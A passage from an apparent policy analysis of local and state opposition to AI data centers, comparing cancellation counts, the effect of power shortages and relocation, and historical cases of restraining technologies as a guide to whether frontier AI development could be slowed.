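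The same survey shows how easily a poll can exaggerate the issue's political weight. The pollsters asked half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. They asked the other half whether these positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes.

### What the project counts measure

Heatmap, a sustainability publication, counted two American data centers canceled over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs and sells its detailed findings, uses a wider definition that includes delays in its *Q1 2026* report. Its total for 2025 appears in Fortune (2026), and its figures for the second quarter of 2026 appear in TechSpot's *AI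 data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a separate count of cancellations from Relae, which also tracks these projects.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
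| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Opposition grew between 2024 and 2026, but the rows can't be added up, because a project that stalls in March and is canceled in June could be counted in two quarters. A delay of a few months also costs a developer far less than a refusal. Fortune reported that more than 20 projects were canceled in the first quarter of 2026. If they were among the 75 that Data Center Watch counted, most of the 75 had not been canceled.

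The dollar figures are also for planned investment, which developers may exaggerate and would usually spend over several years. A few huge projects can dominate the totals. Twenty projects accounted for $98 billion between April and June 2025 (Fortune, 2026), well over half of that year's total.

Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects in Relae's count and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are the hardest to interpret, because a developer facing protests may also have failed to find a customer or enough electricity.

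Shortages of power and equipment were also delaying data centers. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported the research firm Sightline Climate's estimate that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late or never open. It blamed limited power and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition. A contractor told Construction Dive (2026) that some electrical equipment took more than 40 to 60 weeks to arrive. A town's refusal therefore matters most where the builder could otherwise have gotten power and equipment on time.

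### Did the capacity go elsewhere?

The data center projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035, which is a modest share but a noticeable one for a single year of cancellations.

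Developers kept proposing more data centers. Construction Dive reported that the number of planned projects tracked by the research firm Cleanview rose 203% between March and August 2026. The number of operating data centers in the same database rose 124%, more than the country could have opened in five months, so Cleanview was probably adding existing sites it had missed. If its coverage of planned and operating sites improved equally, planned projects grew by about 35% relative to operating ones.

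None of these counts tracks whether refused projects were replaced elsewhere, so the share of capacity that moved is unknown. Individual cases show how capacity can move. In May 2026 the planning commission in Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against advancing a data center on city land, according to the newsletter writer John Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*. In June the federal government approved a data center on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city.

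States can also take away a town's power to refuse. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certain data centers from local rules on zoning, noise and construction, according to Kump. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after the community voted against it, Fortune reported in May. The developer had sued, and the township settled. A small township may give up a legal right because it can't afford to defend it against a company with billions of dollars.

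Other places want the projects. Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Moving there doesn't override the decisions of the towns that refused, since they only wanted to keep data centers away from themselves. But when a project moves to a new site, the earlier refusal slows AI development only through the time and money lost in moving.

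Opponents have also stopped some large projects for good. In July 2026 two developers abandoned plans in Prince William County, Virginia, for what could have been the world's largest data center campus, and the county's board unanimously rejected another of similar scale, according to ServerNews' *Ещё один ИИ ЦОД, претендовавший на звание самого крупного в мире* (2026). A statewide ban would be harder for developers to avoid than a county's refusal, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban, Data Center Watch reported.

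Texas had no data center cancellations in 2025 despite heavy construction, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. But by August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted the state as a center of AI, was pausing approvals. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes protections. Cleanview estimates that about 40% of the data center capacity planned in the United States is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. If those governors keep their promises, builders will have far fewer places to build.

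### Which conditions does AI meet?

Restraint has been easiest to maintain when a few suppliers controlled the technology, outsiders could see what they were doing, someone had the legal power or the money to stop them, and customers had an acceptable substitute.

| Technology | Few suppliers? | Easy to see? | Who could stop it? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Partly, through publications | Scientists and those funding them | Other experiments |
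| Human cloning | Yes | A birth would be hard to hide for long | Governments in many countries | Fertility treatment, adoption |
| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Congress | Ordinary jets |
| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Regulators, states and some counties | Coal and gas |
| Modified crops in Europe | Yes | Yes, by testing plants | The EU and national governments | Ordinary seeds |
| Police facial recognition | No | Seldom | Some cities and states | Other suppliers' systems |
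| AI data centers | No | Yes | Local and state governments | Another site |
| Frontier AI development | Yes, at any one time | Only partly | No one with a tested legal power | Existing models, for many users |

Data centers meet the conditions that matter most to a town trying to block one. They are too big to hide and need permits, so opponents know whom to pressure and when. But substitutes can weaken restraint as well as support it. Ordinary jets served travelers who might have flown on an American supersonic plane, so the country could do without one. A developer that can't build in Ohio, however, can build much the same data center in Louisiana, so local opposition may only move the project.

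Only a handful of labs can afford to develop frontier AI, and they depend on a small number of chip makers. Other companies are months behind them, though, so stopping today's leaders would not keep the number of frontier developers small. Outsiders can see a data center being built, but they can't tell by looking at it whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and better algorithms are even harder to detect.

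Long Island's politicians had the power to keep the Shoreham nuclear plant closed. No American authority yet has a comparable, tested power to halt an AI training run. California's proposed speed limit would create a power closer to that if legislators fill in the missing numbers and close the gaps.

Many users could make do with existing AI models and would lose only the improvements. But existing models are not good enough for a company whose rival has better ones, or for an army that fears its enemy has them. Long Island did not have to worry about rivals when it rejected nuclear power, but an AI company or government that stops development has to, unless its rivals stop too.
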